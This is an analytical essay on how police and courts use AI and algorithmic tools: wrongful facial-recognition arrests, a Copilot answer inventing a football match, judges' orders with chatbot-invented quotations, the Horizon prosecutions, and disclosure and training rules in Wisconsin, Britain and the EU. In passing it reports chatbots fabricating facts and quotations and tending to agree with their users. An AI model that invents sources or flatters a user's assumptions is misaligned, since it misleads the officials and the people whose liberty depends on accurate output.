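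Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024) describes the agreement as a compromise and not an admission of liability, so no court ruled on what the detective had done. According to MIRS News' *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit*, Williams received $300,000, and the police agreed not to arrest anyone or hold a lineup based only on a facial recognition match. They also agreed to train officers and to audit every case since 2017 in which they had used the technology to get an arrest warrant. In its *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024), the ACLU, which negotiated these safeguards, considers them the best practices in the country but still calls police use of the technology "deeply problematic".

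The ban on lineups is the least obvious of these terms, because a witness who picks out the suspect's photograph seems to provide separate evidence. In a brief for another Detroit case, *Woodruff v. Detroit*, the ACLU (2024) argued that an identification based only on a face search is inherently suggestive. The software chose the suspect because of a resemblance to the culprit, and the witness is likely to choose the same person for the same reason. The same problem arises when an officer compares the two faces. Detectives need some knowledge of how the software selects people to recognize this problem.

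A rule against relying on a face recognition match alone helps only if officers follow it. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next year after he showed he had not been at the bank. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), he says in his complaint that the department's policy already treated face matches only as leads.

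In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". At this stage a judge decides only whether the allegations would justify a claim if they were true, so the ruling does not establish that the detective made such an arrest, and he denies wrongdoing. But the judge did see good reason to believe that no warrant would have been issued if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

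In the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), a Florida man named Dillon similarly alleges that an officer left information out of a warrant application about an incident at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. The omissions included the poor quality of the picture the police had searched with, and number-plate records indicating that Dillon's vehicles had not been in the county around that time. The suspect was supposedly a "regular" at the restaurant, but Dillon lived in Fort Myers, hundreds of miles away.

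A judge could weigh all of that without knowing anything about AI. The judge who signs a warrant also relies on the match, but only through the officer's account of it, so the officer's disclosures matter more than the judge's knowledge of software.

### The arrest of Angela Lipps

Facts about a match can also get lost between police departments. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) describes the complaint of Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman who had never been to North Dakota. A woman had used a fake identity document to steal from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the document's photograph through facial recognition software, which returned a social media picture of Lipps as a possible lead. A Fargo detective then requested a warrant. The complaint does not accuse him of using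 the software himself.

Police arrested Lipps in July 2025 while she was babysitting. She spent more than five months in jail, until her bank records showed she had been in Tennessee during the thefts. By then she had lost her home and car. For part of that time, Tennessee was also dealing with alleged probation violations from earlier, unrelated conduct, so the match may not account for all of her detention.

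A fake document may show someone other than the person who carries it. If this one did, even perfect software could have led the police to the wrong woman, and the detective could not have learned of that risk from a published error rate. He needed to know which picture had been used in the search. He could then have compared Lipps with the woman in the banks' surveillance footage, who, according to the complaint, had a different build, facial features and tattoos.

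Vagle's *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, a law professor's essay from September 2026, builds a broader argument on this case. Agnotology is the study of how people deliberately produce ignorance, and Vagle argues that AI tools can produce ignorance too. Police cannot see how the software reached its answer, and they stop looking for other answers because this one looks like the best. They defer to the software through automation bias, or what Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender, and they can blame it when it is wrong.

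The Lipps case is better evidence that police stop investigating than that the software's hidden workings are the problem. Vagle writes that an investigation before the arrest would easily have found the facts that cleared her, and police could have checked her bank statements without understanding how the software worked. The software's manufacturer had said that trained officers must corroborate its results independently. It is also unclear whether anyone let the software replace their own judgment. The detective may have trusted the investigator who passed on the lead, or had too little time to check it.

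Vagle's case for examining how an AI system works is stronger after an error. He compares AI to anti-lock brakes and aircraft electronics, where investigators need to know how a device works to find the cause of an accident and prevent another. Bank records could free Lipps, but they could not show why the software had matched her to the culprit. The size of the collection it searched, which Vagle puts at billions of photographs taken from the internet, may be part of the reason. If one person in ten million looks enough like a culprit to produce a false match, a collection covering a billion people contains about 100 lookalikes, and if the culprit isn't in it, even the closest match is an innocent person.

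The evidence for Vagle's worry that police will avoid blame is mixed. Fargo's then police chief admitted "investigative errors" in March 2026 and said the facial recognition tool should not have been used. But the city denies all of Lipps's allegations and has asked a court to dismiss her $10 million lawsuit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026). The Osorio ruling, which came after Vagle's essay, is evidence against his view that good-faith use of AI can protect police departments. The judge held that, at that stage of the case, the detective did not have qualified immunity, which often shields American officials from damages.

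An ordinary check would probably have prevented most of these arrests, but that is partly because wrongful arrests are more likely to come to light when the person can prove their innocence. Lipps had bank records, and Osorio could show that he was somewhere else. Someone who was home alone on the day of the crime may have no such evidence and may never clear their name. Detectives in such cases have a greater need to know how often matches are wrong, because they may have little other evidence.

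Nobody appears to have measured how the arrests of Lipps and Williams affected community trust in Fargo or Detroit. *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) reports that Lipps no longer trusts law enforcement. The police apologised for any effect on community trust, but did not apologise to her.

### A football match that never took place

In November 2025, supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv could not attend their team's match against Aston Villa in Birmingham. West Midlands Police had recommended giving them no tickets. The force's case mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham that never took place. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that Microsoft's chatbot Copilot generated the false reference.

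Whoever used the statement evidently took it for a fact. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told Parliament that the police "do not use AI" and blamed a Google search. PC Gamer's *UK police apologise to parliament* quotes his January 2026 letter correcting this, in which he said he had learned the truth while the force was preparing its response to an official inspection. If so, he could not have disclosed the use of AI earlier, because he didn't know about it. A police force can be open about its use of chatbots only if its staff keep track of when they use them.

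Anyone could have checked the claim in minutes by looking up West Ham's past matches. Following the guidance quoted by Commsrisk, under which users of generative AI ask for sources and check them, would have been enough to catch the error. The only thing the user needed to know about how Copilot works is that it can produce false statements as fluently as true ones. Knowing its average error rate might have prompted the user to check, but could not have shown that this particular statement was false.

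The officers might have recommended the ban even without the West Ham match. HMICFRS's *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026) is the police inspectorate's letter to the Home Secretary, who had asked for a rapid review of the intelligence behind the force's assessment. The chief inspector concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the recommendation, as Jacques (2026) reports in *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*. Officers who already favoured a ban would be less likely to question a claim that supported it, just as participants in Spillner and colleagues' experiment spent less time on advice that agreed with them.

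Vagle warns that chatbots can make this worse because they tend to agree with their users. Whether that happened here depends on how someone worded the request to Copilot. A question such as "What trouble have Maccabi fans caused in England?" implies that they caused some.

The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, announced on 14 January 2026 that she had lost confidence in Guildford, according to UnHerd (2026). In August, after he had left the force, the IOPC (2026), the police watchdog, named him among five people whose conduct it was investigating. Being under investigation does not mean that he committed misconduct.

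Mahmood's statement is the clearest sign of lost trust, but it was one politician's judgment. It came on the same day as the inspectorate's letter about bias, and after Guildford had given Parliament wrong information, so it can't show how much damage the use of AI alone did. Nobody appears to have surveyed the public's trust in the force before and after these events.

### Court orders with invented quotations

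In 2025 two American federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, issued orders containing errors that their staff had drafted with help from generative AI. According to MeriTalk, Wingate's order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the law and referred to declarations by four people unconnected to the case. Neals's order contained made-up quotations from earlier cases. Neals explained in a letter that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Admit to Using AI After Made-Up Rulings Called Out* (2025).

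The parties were harmed first, because a court had ruled on their dispute using words nobody had said or written. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* lists fake quotes attributed to defendants among the errors.

FedScoop reports that both judges also blamed premature docketing, which put the drafts on the public record, presumably before anyone had finished checking them. Looking up the cited cases, as lawyers routinely do, would have exposed the invented quotations without any special knowledge of AI. Knowing the chatbot's error rate would have shown why the check was worth the trouble. If a chatbot invents 2 percent of its quotations, an order containing 30 of them has a 45 percent chance of including at least one invented quotation.

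Wingate removed his flawed order from the record, saying that he wanted "to maintain the public's trust" and that leaving it there would be confusing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *As Judges Admit AI Drafted Faulty Orders, Sen. Grassley Demands Oversight*. His reasoning reverses the usual argument that openness earns trust. A copy clearly marked as withdrawn would have avoided the confusion and let outsiders see what had gone wrong. If the removal preserved people's confidence, they might have lost it on seeing the order. Senator Chuck Grassley published both judges' letters in October, so the public learned of the errors anyway. No survey seems to have tested whether the errors, or the attempt to remove one of the orders, affected trust in the courts.

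In a more recent Arizona case, a judge learned that the arresting officer had used an AI tool to help write the report on a drunk-driving arrest. The judge then found no probable cause and released the suspect (Henderson, 2026, *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*).

This disclosure lowered the judge's trust in the report, which is consistent with the experiments on disclosure. How much the judge's trust should have fallen depends on what the officer had seen. If a driver failed a breath test, that is still true when software wrote the sentence reporting it. But the judge had good reason to doubt the report if it was unclear which statements came from the officer's own observation. Questioning the officer about each important statement would settle that better than explaining how the software writes.

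### The Horizon prosecutions

The largest of these failures involved the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which did not use AI. Faults in the software made money appear to be missing from branches, many of them run by self-employed subpostmasters. According to BCS (2025), a professional body for computing, prosecutors wrongfully charged more than 900 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015, and courts convicted many of them of crimes such as theft and false accounting.

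The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that in every prosecution based on Horizon data, the Post Office or another prosecuting authority had claimed or implied that the data was "wholly reliable". Prosecutors used the data as proof that branches had lost money, and argued that only dishonesty could explain the losses. The law presumed that computer evidence was accurate unless there was reason to doubt it, so subpostmasters who blamed the computer needed evidence of faults. The Post Office was best placed to have that evidence.

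RTÉ's *UK Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* reports that the inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, found that a number of senior people at the Post Office knew the version of Horizon in use until 2010 was capable of error. He concluded that the Post Office had "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", which left the judges, juries and defendants, who most needed to know about the errors, unaware of them.

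A correct figure for Horizon's overall accuracy could still have misled a court, just as a supplier's accuracy figure can mislead a police officer assessing a face match. When theft is rare, a system can be right about nearly every account even if half of the shortfalls it reports are false. A jury deciding whether a shortfall proves theft needs to know what proportion of reported shortfalls are false.

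Knowing how the system worked would have mattered more in the Horizon cases than in the cases of mistaken identity. Lipps could point to bank records independent of facial recognition. But Horizon was the record of how much money a branch should have, so a subpostmaster without separate accounts had little to compare it with. Showing that a shortfall was false could require an expert to examine the software and its logs, or evidence that other branches had the same problem. This supports Garrett and Rudin's argument that defendants need access to the systems used against them, although the judge would not have had to read the code.

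Prosecutors in England and Wales could also have prevented many of the convictions by following their existing duty to disclose material that might undermine their case. If they had disclosed Horizon's known faults, defendants would have had grounds to challenge the presumption that the computer was right. That presumption applied regardless of how often Horizon made mistakes, so by Jacovi and Miller's test the courts' trust in the system was unwarranted.

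Railton's *We apologise unreservedly* reports that the Post Office and the government's compensation schemes had paid more than £1.2 billion to 9,100 people by the time the Post Office responded to the first volume of the inquiry's report. According to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*, the rest of the report was delayed until September 2026 at the earliest, and the police were waiting for it before recommending criminal charges.

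City AM's *Without professional standards in tech, an AI Post Office scandal is inevitable* argues that the Post Office scandal left several professions needing to rebuild public trust. The claim is plausible, but it is a commentator's opinion, not a measurement. Measuring the loss of trust would require asking people who or what they had stopped trusting, since someone could be furious with the Post Office's managers and lawyers and still believe computer output.

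## Official rules on disclosure, training and warnings

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The pre-sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, the commercial tool with a secret formula, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the scores along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record. The sentence was six years in prison and five of supervision.

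Loomis appealed, partly because the calculation was secret and he could not check its accuracy. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence and let judges keep using COMPAS, with conditions. A judge may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. A judge may consider the score when deciding whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, but it cannot be the deciding factor. Every pre-sentencing report with a COMPAS score must also carry a written warning about the tool's limits.

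### What the Wisconsin warning leaves out

The court expected its warning to help judges assess "the appropriate weight" to give a score. This replaces the requirement in the second claim, that users understand a tool, with a duty to give them a notice. The table lists the warning's five cautions beside what a judge would still need to know.

| What the warning says | What the judge would still need to know |
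|---|---|
| The maker keeps the weighting of factors and the calculation secret | Which facts raised this score, and whether the judge has already counted them |
| Scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals | What share of this group reoffends |
| Some studies question whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk | How large the difference is, and for whom |
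| The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin | How often people with this score reoffend in Wisconsin |
| The tool's makers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not sentencing | Little more, since a judge can act on this by not using the score to set the sentence |

Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 30 percent chance of reoffending and then sees a high score. The warning gives reasons to doubt the score but does not indicate how much to discount it. One judge could follow the warning by ignoring the score, and another by raising the estimate to 60 percent instead of 70.

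The court's opinion contains more useful information than the warning it ordered. It cites a review of studies that measured COMPAS's predictive validity at between 0.50 and 0.73, apparently on the same scale as the Colorado tool's 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. It also cites an analysis of Florida data in which COMPAS was far more likely to overrate the risk of black defendants than of white ones, a finding the maker disputes. The warning includes none of these results. The justices wrote that they were in no position to evaluate the research, but trial judges, who have to weigh the scores, are hardly better able to evaluate it.

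The court also could not establish what a score meant. The state said that the tool compared men with men and women with women, while Loomis argued that it treated being male as a risk factor in itself. If the state was right, a woman's high score means that her risk is high compared with other women's. The same score might then correspond to a 30 percent risk for a woman and 50 percent for a man (invented figures), and a judge who did not know this would overestimate the risk from women. The court approved the use of gender because it appeared to improve accuracy, but did not settle how the tool used it, and the warning does not mention gender.

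Loomis's own case gives little reason to think that warnings work. His report already had one, which said that risk scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The prosecutor nevertheless asked the judge to use the scores in choosing a sentence, and the judge cited them in refusing probation. The judge later said that the sentence would have been exactly the same without them, and the Supreme Court accepted this. If so, the scores had no effect on the sentence for the warning to prevent. But the warning may have failed, because people are poor judges of what they would have decided without information they had seen.

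Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers, and the court had refused to accept a brief from the company that made it. She wanted trial judges to explain on the record how a tool's strengths and weaknesses bear on the case. This is a better rule than requiring a warning, which a judge can receive without reading, because an explanation would show other people whether the judge had understood the score. It would also take time, which she acknowledged trial courts lack.

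The ruling did somewhat more for Loomis, the subject of the decision. He had the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about him, such as how many times the police had arrested him (12). He could have corrected a mistake in those answers, but because the formula was secret, he could not have shown that the correction should change his score.

### The House of Lords inquiry

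In Britain, the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee wanted to go much further than a notice. Its report, *Technology rules* (2022), followed a ten-month inquiry that focused on the police. Legal Futures' *Peers call for national body to regulate use of AI* quotes the committee's finding of "significant and worrying" evidence that users were "failing to engage, in a meaningful way" with the output of automated systems. According to SCL's *Justice and Home Affairs Committee publishes report on new technologies* (2022), the committee thought that officials could overrate or misread outputs and that challenges to those outputs could be suppressed.

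Its proposals included rules for informing both the public and users:

- **A register.** Public bodies would have to publish an entry for every advanced algorithm used in applying the law that affects individuals, with penalties for leaving entries incomplete.
- **Certification.** A new national body would test each tool against minimum scientific standards before anyone could deploy it.
- **Training.** Officers and officials who use such tools would have to take it, as would people working in the administration of justice.
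- **Design.** Tools would have to show users how certain an output was and encourage them to question it.

The committee also wanted research into how predictive algorithms affect decisions, which suggests it knew there was little evidence about which training would help.

In a debate on the report, recorded in Hansard's *Technology Rules* (2022), the committee's chair, Baroness Hamwee, asked how a police officer who does not understand a technology can know whether it has made a mistake. She also predicted that the right standards would make citizens and the police trust the tools more. An officer who does not understand a tool can still often find a mistake by checking other evidence. Her prediction holds only for tools that meet the standards. A certification scheme that worked would also reject some tools that people currently trust.

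The government rejected the main proposals in June 2022. Computer Weekly's *Government rejects Lords police tech inquiry recommendations* quotes the government's argument that certification can "create false confidence and be prohibitively costly". In the debate that November, the Home Office minister Lord Sharpe said that transparency was "not optional" for the police, but that compulsory rules could turn it into "a tick-box exercise", according to Hansard. He added that there was no point in being transparent if people could not understand the information.

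The government was right that a certificate can mislead. The same face-matching software produces a larger share of correct matches where more wanted people walk past, but its certificate would be the same everywhere. That is a reason for certificates to state error rates and test conditions, not a reason to have no central testing. The government left each police force responsible for judging its own tools, although the committee had found that forces lacked both the resources and the expertise to do so.

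Training was the proposal closest to existing practice. Lord Sharpe pointed to national guidance on live facial recognition from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales. Under this guidance, chief officers are to ensure training in how to respond to an alert, what the technology can do, and how it affects the people it scans. The guidance covers only live facial recognition, and inspectors later found investigators treating matches from retrospective facial recognition as evidence.

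### Registers of algorithms

The UK now has a compulsory register, though not the one the committee wanted. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard was voluntary in 2022 and has since become mandatory for central government. Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* describes the standard's two tiers, a plain summary for the public and a detailed account for experts. The tiers are a sensible response to O'Neill's objection that most people cannot assess what institutions disclose, because they give detailed information to the people who can assess it.

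*UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an article on the OECD's website, reports that public bodies had published 125 records by spring 2026. Government departments had also met a target to publish records by the end of 2025 for all the tools within the standard's scope that they had identified by March of that year. The target did not cover the public bodies attached to departments, or tools that departments had failed to identify. So although departments complied, the number of records doesn't show what proportion of the government's algorithms the public can look up.

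Police forces are not part of central government, so the requirement does not cover the tools that most concerned the Lords. Forces have mostly bought AI from their own budgets, according to the UK government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026). This helps explain why nobody has had a complete list. In *Police use of AI*, Cardoso (2026), of the campaign group Liberty, reports that academics at the Probable Futures project mapped more than 70 AI tools in use across England and Wales. According to Statewatch's *England and Wales growing gap between power and regulation of police AI*, it is highly likely that there are others.

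In January 2026 the government published plans for police reform that included a national register of police AI. PoliceAI, a new national centre, is responsible for the register. In June, the National Police Chiefs' Council promised a first public version in the autumn, in *New AI centre to free up frontline time*. Digital Watch's *UK to launch national centre for AI in policing* reports that entries will include details of testing, governance checks and safeguards. Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* (2026) questions whether the register will go far enough or arrive soon enough.

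PoliceAI will also test commercial products under British policing conditions to help chief officers decide what to buy. This is close to the evaluation the Lords proposed, except that chief officers could still buy a tool that did badly. If the register includes the results, both officers and the public could use them. For example, a detective whose force has just bought a face-search tool could look up how often its matches had been correct elsewhere.

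A legal duty to publish does not guarantee useful information. Since February 2025, Australia has required federal agencies to publish statements about their use of AI. A year later, ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reported that many agencies' statements were hard to find or contained little useful information. Lord Sharpe's fear of box-ticking was therefore reasonable, although the voluntary approach he defended left the public with even less information about police tools. Experimenters have not yet used real register entries to test whether publishing such information raises trust.

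### The European Union's postponed duties

The European Union's *AI Act* (2024) goes further than Wisconsin or Britain in requiring that users understand their tools. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include facial recognition that identifies people at a distance, tools that help police assess someone's risk of offending, and tools that help judges interpret facts and law. The Act calls a system's supplier the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer.

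| Article | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system support their staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025, with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| 13 | Providers of high-risk systems supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations and help deployers interpret its output | 2 December 2027 |
| 14 | Providers design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them | 2 December 2027 |
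| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems follow the instructions and give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority | 2 December 2027 |

The last three duties were due to start in August 2026 for police and court systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities, but did not change the wording of the three articles. Systems already in use may have longer to comply. For example, a police force that introduces a risk score in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design has until 2 August 2030.

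The same regulation rewrote Article 4, the only one of the four that already applied. The original required organisations to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff. The new version requires them to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" and adds that they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. The stated reason is that the old duty was a burden, particularly for smaller businesses. That is a fair reason to relax the duty for a small business that uses a chatbot, but the change applies equally to police forces. Although a force need not ensure that any officer learns anything in particular, it must still take account of how its staff will use a system and on whom, so a general video about AI may not be enough.

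Once Article 13 applies, it should supply much of the information a user needs to weigh an output. Instructions must state how accurate a system is, what circumstances could reduce its accuracy and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups. They cannot cover how many wanted people pass a given camera or how well a given officer tells faces apart, because only the deployer can find that out, and Article 26 does not clearly require it to. The instructions also go to the organisation, so patrol officers may never read them.

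For systems that identify people at a distance, Article 14 requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can exempt the police where this would be disproportionate. The rule gives less protection if the two people make the same mistakes. Suppose each of them wrongly accepts 30 percent of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only 9 percent, but if the same lookalikes fool both of them, the figure stays at 30 percent. Their mistakes may overlap because they are comparing the same two faces, which the software matched for their resemblance.

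The Act gives the public less information about police systems than it gives users. It creates a database of high-risk systems, but police systems go into a section the public cannot see.

### Judges, chatbots and police reports

Guidance to judges on chatbots mostly covers what judges should know and check, and rarely requires them to disclose that they used one. The judiciary of England and Wales first issued guidance in December 2023 and has revised it since. It explains that public chatbots predict plausible text rather than look up answers in authoritative databases, and it makes judges personally responsible for material produced in their name. It also says judges generally need not describe the preparatory work behind a judgment, so they can follow the guidance and use a chatbot without disclosing it.

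The American federal courts adopted interim guidance in July 2025, the same summer that two of their judges issued orders containing AI errors. The guidance advises against delegating decisions to AI, recommends that users independently verify AI output, and leaves them to consider whether to disclose that they used AI. A California court rule from the same year requires disclosure only for published work that consists entirely of AI output, so a court that rewrites one paragraph of a chatbot's draft does not have to disclose it.

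This emphasis makes sense because checking, unlike a label, can prevent the main danger, which is invented quotations and facts. But nobody outside the judge's chambers can tell whether the checking took place.

Laws on police reports combine the two approaches. A 2025 Utah law requires police reports written wholly or partly with generative AI to include a disclaimer and the author's certification that they checked the report for accuracy. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a disclosure and the officer's signature. Police agencies there must also keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the final report, and must record which footage or audio the software used.

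The label informs the prosecutor, judge and defence lawyer, who also use the report. It can have a large effect, as when the Arizona judge released a suspect after learning that AI had helped with the report, but it does not show which sentences to doubt. California's saved drafts are more useful because they let someone check whether the officer reviewed the report properly before signing it. If the software adds an unsupported statement to one report in 20 (an invented rate), about ten of every 200 reports should contain one. An officer who signed 200 reports without changing a word would almost certainly have missed some.

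These laws cover reports, but officers can use chatbots for many other tasks, such as researching a suspect or assessing the risk of disorder at a football match. As of November 2026, no statewide or federal rule in the United States appears to deal specifically with officers' use of chatbots their department has not approved. Utah requires each police agency to have a policy on generative AI but leaves most of its content to the agency. Unapproved use is also the hardest kind to disclose, because the department may not know about it, as happened at West Midlands Police.

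### Which rules organisations follow

Organisations seem to comply better with rules on informing the public than with rules on informing users, at least on paper. Anyone can count published records, and British departments met their deadline. Even in Australia, where results were poor, a researcher could check the agencies from outside. Compliance is better than the content of the records, because a record can satisfy the rule without including an error rate.

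Compliance with the duty to inform users is much harder to judge because hardly anyone measures it. The available evidence comes from inspections, court cases and fieldwork, and it is discouraging. Virginia's judges received two slides on their risk tool, London officers heard an exaggerated claim about their system at a briefing, and a Kentucky detective allegedly ignored his department's policy on face matches. Only the detective would have broken a rule, so the evidence may partly reflect how few binding rules there were. The evidence also comes from cases that attracted attention, whereas the British figures cover every department.

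Rules for users could be as easy to audit as a register. A police force could ask its officers what share of the camera's alerts are correct, and a court could ask its judges how many people labelled "high risk" reoffend. Each could then publish how many knew the answer. The EU's original literacy duty at least implied a standard that staff could fail to reach, but the 2026 amendment removed it.
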